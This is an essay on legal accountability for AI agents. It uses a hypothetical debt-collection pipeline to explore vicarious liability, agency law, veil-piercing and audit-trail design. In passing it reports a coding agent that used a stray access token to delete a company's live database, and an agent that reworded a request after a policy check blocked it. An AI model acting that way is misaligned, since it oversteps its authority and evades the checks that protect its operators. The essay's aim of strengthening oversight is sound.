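# Designing audit trails for AI agents so that courts can trace responsibility

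## How responsibility gets lost in an automated pipeline

An audit trail for AI agents is a linked set of records from which an outsider can reconstruct what the agents did, what data and software versions they used, and who authorized them to act. Courts particularly need such records because they can order only a legal person, meaning a human being or a company, to pay for a loss. Anyone harmed by an automated system therefore has to connect the harm to such a person. Two old doctrines can help. Vicarious liability holds one person liable for a wrong committed by another, such as an employer for an employee's wrong. Veil-piercing lets a court disregard a company's separate legal personality and hold its owners liable. Both doctrines depend on facts about relationships, and those facts are easily lost when several agents from different suppliers carry out a task in steps.

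### Agents, orchestrators and handoffs

An agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools. It can draft a letter, as a chatbot can, but it can also look up the address, send the letter and enter the date in a database. A pipeline is a task that several agents, tools and people carry out in steps. Many pipelines have an orchestrator, an agent that divides the task and gives parts of it to others. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built its research assistant this way. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*, a lead agent analyses the user's request, plans a strategy and launches several sub-agents that search for information at the same time.

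Other pipelines combine parts from different firms. Srinivasan, writing in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal in 2026, points out that an orchestrator can choose specialist agents from other companies while a task is running, so no human picks the combination that does the work. The deployer, the firm using the system for its own purposes, may not know which agents took part.

A handoff is the point at which one agent, tool or person passes work, data or authority to another. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs*, a guide for software developers, uses the word only when control moves, as when a triage agent sends a customer to a refund agent, which then owns the reply. If a manager agent instead calls a summarising agent as a tool, the manager still owns the answer, so the guide doesn't count it as a handoff. The guide is about software design, but the distinction could matter in litigation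 because it bears on which supplier's agent was in charge when something went wrong. According to the guide, a handoff can also carry a filtered history. The receiving agent may therefore have had less information than the one before it, and a record of its output alone would not show this.

### The Harbour case

In a hypothetical example, Harbour Holdings owns Harbour Collections LLC, a limited liability company that collects debts and has $20,000 of capital and $50,000 of insurance. Collections runs an orchestrator from vendor A, a records-matching agent from vendor B, and a tool that files papers with a court. The orchestrator sends an unpaid debt to the matching agent, which searches for the debtor. The orchestrator then passes the match to the filing tool, which prepares the papers to freeze the matched person's bank account. A Collections employee approves each filing before it goes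 out.

One day the matching agent picks the wrong person. The filing goes through and her account is frozen, which costs her $180,000. One employee approved 900 filings that day, spending about 20 seconds on each. Holdings had set Collections' targets, and every night it sweeps the revenue out of Collections.

If she wins against Collections alone, she can recover at most $70,000 from its capital and insurance, which leaves her at least $110,000 short. To recover the rest, she has to hold someone else liable, but the other parties each have a defense, and all of these defenses may be true. Vendor B can say that matching software makes mistakes and that checking the matches was Collections' job. Vendor A can say that its orchestrator passed on exactly what it received. The employee can say that the software proposed the match and the targets left no time to examine it. Holdings can say that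 it never filed anything.

### Accountability sinks

In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the economist and former bank regulator Dan Davies calls this kind of arrangement, which produces decisions for which no person can be made to answer, an accountability sink. In a Salon interview, *Why the world stopped making sense* (2025), Davies adds that the mechanism can be social, legal or managerial as well as organisational. A written policy or a computer program can serve as one. For an arrangement to be a sink, "it has to break a link", according to a passage from the book quoted in Working Library's *Accountability sinks*. The reaction of the person affected by a decision must not reach the operation of the system. For example, a hotel guest whose room is not ready because a distant executive cut the cleaning staff can complain to the desk clerk, who can offer a voucher, but the complaint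 does not reach the executive.

Davies's starkest example, reproduced at length in *Accountability sinks* by 250bpm, comes from Schiphol Airport in 1999. A cargo of 440 ground squirrels arrived from Beijing without import papers. Nobody could forward the animals or send them back, and airport staff put them all into an industrial shredder on the orders of a Dutch government department. The airline KLM later called the order unethical and said that its employees had acted "formally correctly" in obeying it, yet had made an "assessment mistake". Davies observes that the system's only safeguard was a vague hope that the people in the shed would disobey if the instructions became grotesque enough, and that it is not realistic to expect someone to follow orders 99 times and act independently on the hundredth. Harbour's safeguard has the same design with worse odds, because it works only if the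 employee departs from routine on the one bad filing in 900.

Davies partly defends sinks. He told Salon that he spent about a year writing a book against them before concluding that no modern economy could run on individuals personally owning every decision. Some decisions should follow a rule regardless of who applies it. Litigants, for example, want a judge to apply the written law and not a private prejudice. A reader's comment on the 250bpm essay adds that a mayor or a president would find it much harder to pressure a judge who must follow rules and is overseen by appeal courts. The essay itself cites academic tenure, which frees scientists to pursue risky work without justifying it to administrators, and the managers at Bell Labs and Xerox PARC who shielded their researchers from demands for quick results. One commenter accepted the Bell Labs example, but another objected that such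 a manager is the opposite of a sink, since the manager personally took on the accountability from which the researchers were free.

That objection seems right, and it suggests that a shield is useful when the person affected can still get the decision changed. A judge who follows a rule is protected from improper pressure, but gives reasons, and the losing party can appeal. Davies takes a similar view, telling Salon that the broken feedback link needs rebuilding more than accountability as such. An audit trail need not destroy the useful kind of shield, because recording who approved a filing doesn't settle who should pay for it. The company form is also a useful sink in ordinary cases, since it lets people invest without risking everything they own. It would take evidence to establish whether Holdings has used it for that purpose or to put Collections' debts out of reach.

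### Many hands, and the nearest pair

Responsibility can also become diffuse without anyone intending it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this in 1996 as the problem of many hands, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, 2022) updated the analysis. No one person makes all the decisions in a company that produces software. Separate teams and outside suppliers write different modules, the finished system depends on other systems, and hardware can fail. The most visible cause of an accident is therefore often removed from the decision that mattered. Machine learning involves even more people, because developers commonly build on pre-trained models that many people elsewhere have worked on. Vendor B's matching agent, for example, may well use a model that vendor B did not make.

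Nissenbaum also lists the habit of treating "bugs" as a natural hazard among the barriers to accountability. Cooper and colleagues argue that statistical software has made this excuse more plausible, because a developer who promises 94% accuracy can present any particular error as one of the expected misses. The excuse is weaker at Harbour than it sounds, because a firm that chooses the volume of filings can estimate how many errors to expect and decide how much checking to pay for. Even a matching agent that was right 99.9% of the time would produce, on average, about one wrong debtor in every 900 filings.

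People also blame the computer, which Nissenbaum likened to blaming the bullet in a shooting. California has barred the most direct form of that defence. Srinivasan notes that AB 316, a state law in force since January 2026, prevents those who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law does not settle which of several firms should pay. A court must trace the harm to decide that, and Cooper and colleagues regard tracing through many hands as a technical problem that people can solve rather than a limit on what anyone could know.

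When responsibility can't be traced, blame tends to fall on the person closest to the failure. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, except that the person protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame. One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but the designers had built the misleading displays and the managers had ignored filters that kept clogging.

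Harbour's employee is in much the same position. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, warn that constant approval can produce habituation, fatigue and superficial consent, and 900 approvals in a day looks like a clear case. Software engineer Kyle Kingsbury, quoted in Willison (2026), expects companies to employ people as "meat shields" for machine-learning systems, including subcontractors the company can sacrifice when the system misbehaves.

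Blaming the employee could still help the claimant, because an employer is usually liable for an employee's carelessness at work. But the employer here is Collections, which has only $70,000. If the inquiry stops at the person who clicked "approve", the crumple zone at Harbour protects the company that set the pace as well as the software.

### Why an ordinary log is not enough

Collections almost certainly has logs, which are entries that software records as it runs, mainly so that engineers can find faults. The log from the day of the freeze might contain one line for the match, one with the employee's user name and the time of approval, and one confirming that the filing tool worked. An engineer would conclude from these lines that nothing had crashed. But because a lawyer would find one human name repeated 900 times and nothing about targets, such a thin record helps make the employee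 a crumple zone for blame.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes logging, which serves debugging, from audit, which produces structured evidence for adjudication. Because their purposes differ, so do their contents. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, define an audit trail as a chronological record that ties technical facts, such as model versions and configurations, to organisational ones, such as owners, approvals and waivers. It should also be tamper-evident, meaning that later changes can be detected. They imagine a bank whose mortgage chatbot misleads a customer. The bank has most of the relevant information, but it is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads, and nobody can assemble a reliable timeline.

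A few missing entries can change what the rest of a log means. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that queries customer records and then sends an email. The log records both actions but omits that a policy check blocked the agent's first attempt, that the agent retried with altered wording, and that a human approved the second version. Without those steps, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent complied with the policy or worked around it. In another of the paper's examples, the log records which agent made a harmful call to an outside service but not which agent had delegated the task to it, so an auditor cannot trace responsibility beyond the immediate actor.

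Approvals need the same care. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a design for systems with many agents, treats a human decision as evidence in its own right and would record who approved, with what authority, when, and what information was on their screen. At Harbour, what the screen showed may be decisive. Twenty seconds might be enough to notice two different dates of birth side by side, but it is far too short to find the mismatch if the screen showed only a name and a button.

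Current practice falls well short of this. *NovaFabric* (2026), a proposal for sealed records of agent runs, surveyed the official documentation of eleven tracing tools in June 2026 and found none that offers cryptographic tamper-evidence for stored traces. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agent systems and found monitoring traces clearly visible in 37, but the placement of checkpoints in only 6 and a way for people to contest an action in 1. Those counts cover only what firms and researchers have published, so private controls may be better. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns the operator of the orchestration layer the job of keeping trails coherent across agents and organisations. At Harbour, that operator is Collections, which is also a likely defendant.

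Even a complete trail is only evidence. According to Shi and DiFranzo, accountability needs a forum that can question an actor and impose consequences. For the woman with the frozen account, that forum is a court. The court must be able to determine from the record which agent acted, and whether the error started in vendor B's matching agent or in something the orchestrator passed to it. It must also be able to determine for whom that agent was acting when it picked her name, and whether the company that ran it was controlled by Collections' own managers or by Holdings, which set the targets and took the revenue every night.

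## What a court must find to hold a firm liable for its agents' acts

A firm can be vicariously liable even if it took all reasonable care. The claimant must prove that the wrongdoer had the right kind of relationship with the firm, usually employment, and committed a legal wrong closely connected with the work. American courts take much of the detail from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of common-law rules that the American Law Institute published in 2006. The UK Supreme Court uses a two-stage test, which it restated in *BXB* in 2023, and considers the relationship first and the connection second.

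This is straightforward for one person in the Harbour pipeline, the employee who approved the filing, because that employee worked for Collections and approving filings was the job. The question is harder for the vendors, which are separate businesses. It is harder still for the agents, because software is not a legal person and cannot commit a tort (a civil wrong such as negligence).

### Employees, contractors and subagents

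Under section 1.01 of the Restatement, an agent in law is a person who agrees to act on another person's behalf and under that person's control. An employee is an agent in law whose principal also has the right to control how the work is done. A firm is liable for torts that its employees commit in the course of their work. It is generally liable for other agents in law only if it authorized their conduct, adopted it afterwards, or led outsiders to believe it had authorized it. It usually isn't liable for an independent contractor who is not its agent in law.

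The UK Supreme Court applied a similar distinction in *Barclays Bank v Various Claimants* (2020). Barclays had sent job applicants to a self-employed doctor for medical examinations, and 126 people alleged that he sexually assaulted them. The bank had arranged the appointments and supplied the form he filled in. The court still held that the bank was not vicariously liable, because the doctor ran an independent business, had other patients and could turn work down.

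Vendor B looks more like that doctor than like a bank clerk. It designed the matching agent, and Collections probably cannot tell it how to compare two records. But Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, argues that such facts don't make a software vendor a mere contractor. Writing about hiring software, Chang points out that a contract calling the vendor an independent contractor doesn't settle the matter, and that a principal still has a right of control even if it never uses that right. An employer can reconfigure the software, audit its results, override a decision or end the contract. Chang concludes that a vendor whose software effectively decides which applicants advance is legally the employer's agent.

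That is plausible under the loose test in section 1.01, but it doesn't show that the vendor resembles an employee. Almost any business customer can change settings or cancel, so if those powers were enough, most software suppliers would be employees. In a 2020 decision that Chang cites, a US federal appeals court contrasted the "minimal level of control" needed for agency with the much more intrusive control that employment requires. A claimant would therefore want evidence of what Collections could change inside the matching process, such as how closely two records had to agree before the agent reported a match.

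Proving that vendor B was an agent in law wouldn't by itself let the claimant recover the rest of the loss. Vicarious liability makes a principal liable for its agent's wrongs, so it would only make Collections liable for vendor B's, and Collections cannot pay in full. To collect from vendor B, the claimant must show that the vendor itself was negligent or sold a defective product, or find a statute that makes an agent in law directly liable. Holdings could also be a principal if it directed the work itself, though this overlaps with the separate rules on parent companies.

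Some duties, which lawyers call non-delegable, stay with a firm even when it hires a competent contractor to do the work. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a ten-year-old suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by a contractor. The UK Supreme Court held that the education authority owed the pupil a non-delegable duty, partly because she was in its care. The woman with the frozen account had no earlier relationship with Collections, so *Woodland* would help her little. Section 7.06 of the Restatement is broader. Under it, a principal that the law requires to protect someone cannot avoid liability by delegating the task, whether or not the delegate is legally its agent. To rely on that section, her lawyer would have to identify a specific duty, for example in the state's rules on freezing bank accounts.

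Under section 3.15 of the Restatement, a subagent is a person whom an agent in law appoints to do part of the principal's work, and the appointing agent needs authority to make the appointment. When an orchestrator passes a task to a matching agent, any such relationship must exist between the firms, because neither program is a person. If Collections bought both products itself, vendor B owes its duties to Collections and is not vendor A's subagent. Vendor B could be a subagent if vendor A ran the orchestrator as a service and let it choose a supplier for the matching during the task. A court would then need to know whether Collections had allowed vendor A to bring in others, and on what terms.

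### The wrong and its connection with the work

An employer is vicariously liable only if its employee committed a wrong. At Harbour, if the approval screen showed too little for a careful person to catch the error in the time available, the employee was probably not negligent, and the vicarious claim would fail. The same facts, however, would support a direct claim that Collections was negligent in designing a check that could not work. If the mismatch was plain on the screen, the vicarious claim would be much stronger. A sensible claimant would plead both claims, and would need evidence of what the employee saw and who set the pace of approvals.

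What the court must find also depends on the tort. Many American states recognize a claim for wrongful garnishment, the use of a court's debt-collection process against the wrong person or property. Only some of them require the claimant to show malice. In those states, a careless match is not enough, and the court must find that a human being acted with malice.

The court must then find that the wrong was connected with the work. Under section 7.07 of the Restatement, employees act within the scope of employment when they perform assigned work or do something subject to the employer's control. They act outside that scope when they pursue an independent course of conduct not intended to serve the employer. In BXB, the UK court asked whether the wrong was so closely connected with authorized activities that it could fairly be treated as done in the course of the job. An elder of the congregation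 had raped a friend at the elder's home. The court accepted that an elder's position was similar to employment, but found the congregation not liable because the elder was not carrying out an elder's duties at the time.

Harbour's employee would clearly meet this test, since approving a bad filing is a poor way of doing the assigned job. An act can also fall within the job even if the employer forbade it. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a driver blocked a rival's bus against express orders, and the company was still liable because the driver was doing the company's business, even though he did it badly.

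The old rule in *Limpus* is useful for agents that break their instructions. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, a consultant's essay (Brinsa, 2026), describes a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. In April 2026 the agent was working in a test environment when it had a problem with its login credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database. The agent broke its written safety rules but never exceeded the access that people had given it. Brinsa sensibly treats instructions and access as separate layers of authority. A court applying *Limpus* would probably give a written prohibition limited weight if the agent was still trying to complete the assigned task. The Restatement's question about what the employee intended is harder to apply to software, so the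 court would have to rely more on the assigned task and the available access.

### Authority, appearance and later approval

Authority matters most when an agent makes a promise or signs a contract, but it can also support liability for torts. Under agency law, an agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants the act done. The law firm FKKS suggests that evidence of an AI agent's actual authority could be an explicit command, a configuration or a permission setting. It adds that a user who repeatedly lets an agent perform one kind of task without intervening may have given implied authority to continue. A court could then examine the principal's conduct instead of the AI agent's belief, which it has no way to examine.

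Apparent authority requires an outsider to reasonably believe that someone or something acts for the principal, and the principal's own conduct must have produced that belief. FKKS expects third parties to argue that whatever an agent on a company's website tells them comes from the company. At Harbour, the court and the bank received papers in Collections' name through a filing account that Collections had set up, so Collections would struggle to persuade either of them that the papers weren't its own. Section 7.08 of the Restatement applies apparent authority to torts that an agent in law commits while dealing with others, and its comments include wrongfully starting legal proceedings among those torts.

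Ratification is approval after the event. A principal that knowingly accepts the benefit of an unauthorized act can become bound as if it had authorized the act from the start. The principal must know the important facts, so a nightly transfer of revenue is weak evidence of ratification if nobody knew that some of the money came from the wrong person. If Collections learned from the account holder's complaint on Monday that it had frozen a stranger's account, and left the freeze in place until Friday, the delay would be strong evidence that it had adopted the filing. A court would need the date of the complaint, the name of the person who read it and a record of what that person did next.

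### When the wrongdoer is software

All of these rules assume that the subordinate is a person. The Restatement's comments expressly exclude computer programs, describing them as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". On a strict reading, then, the matching agent committed no tort when it picked the wrong name, so neither Collections nor vendor B could be vicariously liable.

The simplest approach is to treat the agent as the firm's tool, so that the firm answers for its own conduct in choosing, configuring and supervising it. This fits existing law well but leaves a gap. Suppose Collections bought well-tested matching software, measured its error rate and paid for proper checks, and a bad match still got through. If a human clerk had made the match carelessly, Collections would be liable despite its precautions. With software, the claimant has to show that the firm's own decisions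 were careless, and they may not have been. A firm could therefore reduce its liability by replacing clerks with agents that make the same mistakes.

The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin object to that result in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They accept that AI programs are not responsible actors and that current ones lack intentions in the human sense. They would judge a program's behavior by objective standards and place liability on the people and companies that design, deploy and use it. Courts already apply such standards to people. They can presume that people intended the foreseeable results of their acts, or ask whether they behaved with reasonable care, whatever they had in mind. Ayres and Balkin argue that nobody should get a lower duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human one. At Harbour, a court would ask whether a careful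 clerk with the same two records would have matched them. If not, the firm would be liable, and the court would not have to decide what the software "meant".

The main difficulty is choosing what to compare the agent with. A matching agent may make fewer mistakes than any clerk and still make one that no clerk would. A court will find a bad match careless if it looks at nothing else, but it may find the agent safer than the people it replaced if it looks at the overall error rate. Comparing the agent with a clerk seems fair for tasks that clerks have long performed. It also helps the claimant, who can prove what was in two records more easily than how a vendor tested its product. The comparison is less convincing for work that no person could do, such as searching millions of files in a minute.

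The law on animals offers another model, since it has long held owners liable for their dogs, which cannot themselves commit torts. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) reports on a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard to classify AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether they have a responsible owner. A city's information chatbot resembles a Pomeranian, while a system that ranks emergency patients resembles a pit bull and needs closer regulation. High-risk systems that nobody controls resemble wolves. The analogy helps where ownership is clear, but Harbour's matching agent has both a provider that designed it and a deployer that put it to work, and the analogy doesn't show which of them counts as the owner.

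In *AI and Liability*, the security technologist Schneier (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as legal agents of whoever deploys them, because a company that hired human writers would be liable for their errors. This would close the liability gap for victims of solvent deployers, but it would help the woman in the Harbour case less, because the deployer cannot pay.

### Courts have gone straight to the company

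The leading cases have mostly avoided the theoretical problem by finding that the company itself did something wrong. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told Jake Moffatt, who was booking a flight after a grandmother's death, that it was possible to buy a full-fare ticket and apply for the bereavement discount later. Air Canada's policy required customers to apply before the flight. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, understood the airline to be arguing in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and he rejected that argument. *AB 316* (2025), by the California Senate's Office of Senate Floor Analyses, recounts that the airline had to pay $812.02 in damages and fees, and that it made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

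In *Moffatt*, the tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, though the case is often cited as making companies liable for their chatbots. Air Canada owed its customer a duty to take reasonable care that its information was accurate, and it breached that duty. The tribunal did not need to find that the chatbot had committed a wrong. Its small-claims decision does not bind other courts. Because *Moffatt* involved one company speaking to its own customer, it also offers little guidance on a case with three suppliers and a victim who never dealt with any of them.

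A regional court in Munich went further on 28 May 2026 in a case about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. A search for a publishing house together with the German word for "scam" produced an overview saying that the publisher was known for dishonest practices. The judgment, LG München I (2026), treats these as Google's own statements and not as search results. The overview answered the question with a "yes", organized the material in its own way and added advice. Above all, it linked the publisher to another business, a connection that none of its listed sources made. The court attributed the statements to Google because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms.

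The judges reached that conclusion by comparing the output with its sources, and the same method would work at Harbour. If the orchestrator sent the right name and date of birth and the matching agent returned somebody else's, the error first appeared in vendor B's product. If the wrong date of birth was already in the request, the court would look next at vendor A or Collections' own database.

The Munich ruling gives limited guidance on who must pay damages, because the court granted only an interim injunction, for which German law requires no fault. The publisher had also complained before suing, so the judges could leave open whether Google had to check an overview before anyone objected to it. Google said it would appeal, according to the news report *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*. Still, Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, finds that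 other German courts are reaching similar results under different laws. A Hamburg court applied personality rights to a statement that a chatbot had made up, and a court in Hamm applied unfair-competition law in a decision that can be appealed to the Federal Court of Justice.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a California case, Derek Mobley sued the vendor of a screening platform rather than the employers that used it. He had applied for more than 100 jobs through the platform and received only rejections, often within minutes. US employment discrimination law covers an employer and "any agent" of the employer, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed claims to proceed on the theory that Workday was such an agent. As Chang recounts, the judge read the complaint as describing software that took part in decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. That reasoning would not cover a vendor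 whose product worked like a spreadsheet, sorting applicants by a rule the employer had chosen.

In May 2025 Judge Lin allowed the age discrimination claims to proceed as a nationwide collective action. On 22 June 2026 she also let the plaintiffs pursue claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) explains that the alleged link to California was enough because Workday allegedly designs, develops and operates the tools from there. *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools* (Miller, 2026) reports that the judge considered Workday's alleged participation from its California headquarters sufficient for nationwide claims. These rulings concern whether the allegations are legally adequate, and no court has yet found that Workday discriminated.

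The claim against the vendor in *Mobley* is for direct rather than vicarious liability, because the statute makes the agent in law liable itself. Vendor B would face a similar claim only if a statute on debt collection or court filings extended to a collector's agents in law. For products that only recommend, Chang would ask whether recruiters treat the result as one factor among several or approve it routinely. By that measure, the case that vendor B's agent made the decision would be stronger if an employee approved 900 filings in a day and rejected none than if the same employee had rejected 40.

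### Statutes and the Federal Trade Commission

AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy for harm. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses knew of no defendant who had won with that argument. Business groups worried that courts might read the bill as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved. Legislators amended it in September 2025, and defendants can still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others.

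Those exceptions cover almost everything the parties at Harbour would want to argue. Vendor B could not plead that its agent acted on its own, but it could argue that Collections caused the loss by approving the match without reading it, that nobody could have foreseen that a tentative match would be used to freeze an account, or that vendor A's orchestrator had garbled the request.

A statute can also impose a duty on the company directly. The federal Fair Debt Collection Practices Act protects people who allegedly owe a debt as well as those who do, so it can cover a case of mistaken identity. A collector has a defense if it proves that the violation was an unintentional, genuine error and that it maintained procedures reasonably adapted to avoid such errors. Collections' 20-second approvals would be poor evidence of such procedures.

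Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), took a similar view of autonomy at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. He refused to "anthropomorphize" AI agents and compared them with a hammer, whose user should bear the consequences (Bolt, 2026, *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI*). He also said that where companies had announced that agents broke loose, audit trails later showed that the agents had been following instructions. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, infers that companies effectively face a federal standard and will need unalterable logs of who authorized each task, with what permissions and limits.

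That inference goes too far. Brinsa notes that no rule, statute or court decision supports the remarks. The PocketOS agent also broke its written rules, so an audit trail will not always show an instruction to do the harmful thing. Ferguson's own record suggests a narrower position on vendors. In a 2024 dissent about Rytr, an AI writing tool, Ferguson argued that a provider of a product with lawful uses is liable only when it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break the law. Under that test, evidence of what vendor B knew about Collections' filing practices would be central.

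### Whose knowledge counts

Under section 5.03 of the Restatement, a legal agent's knowledge is imputed to the principal if it is material to the agent's duties. If a Collections employee had read earlier complaints about false matches and dealing with them was part of the job, Collections would normally count as knowing about them. Software has no knowledge in this sense to impute. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, raised a similar concern about hacking law, telling a Senate subcommittee that statutes requiring intentional access fit autonomous agents badly.

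Singapore's Court of Appeal dealt with the problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). B2C2 used an automated program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 a fault in Quoine's system cut off its outside price data, and forced sales went through at about 250 times the market rate, in B2C2's favor. B2C2's programmer had set that price as a fallback for times when the program lacked enough market data. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine argued that the other traders were mistaken about the price and that B2C2 must have known it.

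No one at B2C2 had watched the trades happen, so the majority looked at what the programmer knew from when the program was written until the contracts were made. They asked whether the programmer had expected that such a price could only be accepted by mistake, and had meant to exploit that mistake. They found that the programmer had not, and B2C2 won. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the trades, and he considered the error obvious.

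The majority's approach suits a program that always gives the same output for the same input, which is how the court described B2C2's program. It works poorly for an agent built on a language model, because many people shape such a model and none of them sets its response to a particular request. It also benefits firms where nobody looks at results. The dissent resembles the objective standards that Ayres and Balkin propose, and it would be easier to apply to vendor B's agent. Even under the majority's approach, a court could examine what the people who configured the agent knew. It could ask who chose the matching threshold at Harbour, what error rate that person expected, and whether anyone raised the number of filings after learning of false matches.

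The table below sets out the facts that would prove each element against Collections and the two vendors.

| What the court must find | Fact that proves it | Harbour Collections | Vendor A (orchestrator) | Vendor B (matching agent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship | Who had the right to direct how the work was done | Employed the person who approved the filing | Whether it ran the orchestrator as a service or only supplied it | Whether Collections could change the matching rules or only accept or reject results |
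| A wrong | What a careful person would have noticed with the same information | What the screen showed during the 20 seconds, and how much checking Collections paid for | Whether the orchestrator passed on the debtor's details unchanged | Whether the two records visibly conflicted, and what accuracy the vendor had promised |
| Connection with the work | The assigned task and the access that came with it | Approving filings was the employee's job | Whether its design sent matches to the filing tool without a further check | Whether the search was part of the service it had agreed to provide |
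| Authority | Instructions, permissions and what outsiders could see | The papers went out in its name, through its filing account | Whether it could bring in other suppliers | Whether its terms allowed customers to rely on a match when freezing an account |
| Ratification | When the firm learned the facts and what it did next | Date of the woman's complaint and date it asked for the freeze to end | Unlikely to apply, since nobody filed on its behalf | Unlikely to apply, for the same reason |
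| Knowledge | What responsible people knew before the filing | Earlier complaints about false matches, and who read them | Reports of lost or altered data at handoffs | Known error rates, warnings to customers, and awareness of how Collections used matches |
| A duty the firm cannot delegate | A statute or rule that places the duty on that firm | Debt-collection law and the state's rules on freezing accounts | Only if the statute extends to suppliers or agents in law | Only if the statute extends to suppliers or agents in law |

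## What a court must find to look behind a company that runs agents

A judgment against Harbour Collections would leave the woman with the frozen account at least $110,000 short. She can recover the rest from Harbour Holdings only if a court finds a legal reason for the parent company to pay. Veil-piercing is the best-known reason, but courts treat it as exceptional. A court can also find that the parent committed a wrong of its own, or that the parent must return money it took from the subsidiary. Those findings leave the subsidiary's separate legal personality intact, and they depend on different records.

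### Why the parent does not simply pay

The basic rule in English law is that a company is a separate legal person, even when one person controls it completely. The House of Lords settled this in *Salomon v A Salomon and Co Ltd* (1897). Aron Salomon, a boot manufacturer, had sold his business to a company in which he held 20,001 of the 20,007 shares and his family held the other six. After the company failed, the House of Lords rejected its liquidator's argument that Salomon should pay its debts because the company was only his business under another name.

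American statutes start from the same rule. Open Casebook's *Limited Liability*, a law textbook chapter, quotes Delaware's rule that shareholders are not liable for a corporation's debts except "by reason of their own conduct or acts". LLCs such as Collections have similar protection. The chapter also explains how planners use the rule for "judgment proofing". One company runs the risky business but owns almost nothing. It leases what it needs from a sister company and pays out its cash in regular dividends. Collections, which has $20,000 of capital and makes a nightly transfer to its parent, looks much like such a company. The arrangement is not unlawful in itself.

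The US Supreme Court enforced the separation between companies in *Dewberry Group v Dewberry Engineers* (2025). A trial judge in a trademark case had ordered a property company to pay nearly $43 million, based on its affiliates' profits. The Court unanimously set the award aside because the statute covered only the defendant's profits, and the claimant had neither sued the affiliates nor tried to pierce the veil. The woman in the Harbour case would therefore have to sue Holdings by name and prove a case against it.

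### Control and injustice

State law governs veil-piercing in the United States, and the wording of the tests varies so much that Open Casebook calls them "a mess". Most require a court to find both that the owner dominated the company so thoroughly that it was separate in form only, and that the owner used it to commit a fraud or some other injustice.

In *Walkovszky v Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi injured a pedestrian. The company that owned the taxi had two cabs and $10,000 of insurance, the minimum the state required. William Carlton was a shareholder in ten such companies, which allegedly shared their financing, supplies, repairs, employees and garages. New York's highest court held that these allegations could not make Carlton personally liable. If the ten companies were really one business, the pedestrian might collect from the other nine. To hold Carlton personally liable, he had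 to allege that Carlton was doing business as an individual and moving personal funds in and out of the companies at will. The majority left it to the legislature to raise the insurance minimum. Judge Kenneth Keating dissented, because the owners had allegedly kept the companies short of capital and drained their income, knowing that a large fleet would inevitably have accidents.

Under *Walkovszky*, Collections' low capital would not be enough to make Holdings liable. But suppose Holdings owns several collection companies that share an orchestrator account and the employees who approve filings. Records of that sharing would support a claim against the sister companies, which may have money even if Collections does not.

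*Sea-Land Services v Pepper Source* (1991) held that an unpaid debt is not in itself enough injustice to pierce the corporate veil, since every creditor who tries to pierce it has one. Pepper Source owed Sea-Land, a shipping line, about $87,000 for freight and had no assets. Its owner, Gerald Marchese, ran several companies from one office with one phone line, held no corporate meetings, and used company money for alimony, his children's education and care for a pet. The federal appeals court readily found no real separation between Marchese and the companies, but it sent the case back for proof of a further wrong, such as a parent causing both a subsidiary's liabilities and its inability to pay them, and then escaping those liabilities. Sea-Land eventually won, partly because Marchese had promised payment while making sure that the money would not be there.

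The court's example of the parent fits Harbour closely. The woman would need management records to prove that Holdings' targets led to the bad filing, and bank records to prove that its nightly transfers left Collections unable to pay for it.

She would also need figures to show that Collections had too little capital. In *Baatz v Arrow Bar* (1990), a drunk driver seriously injured a couple on a motorcycle, who sued the owners of the bar that had allegedly served him. The bar's company carried no insurance for such claims. A majority of South Dakota's Supreme Court still dismissed the owners from the case, because the couple had offered no evidence of how much capital a bar needed.

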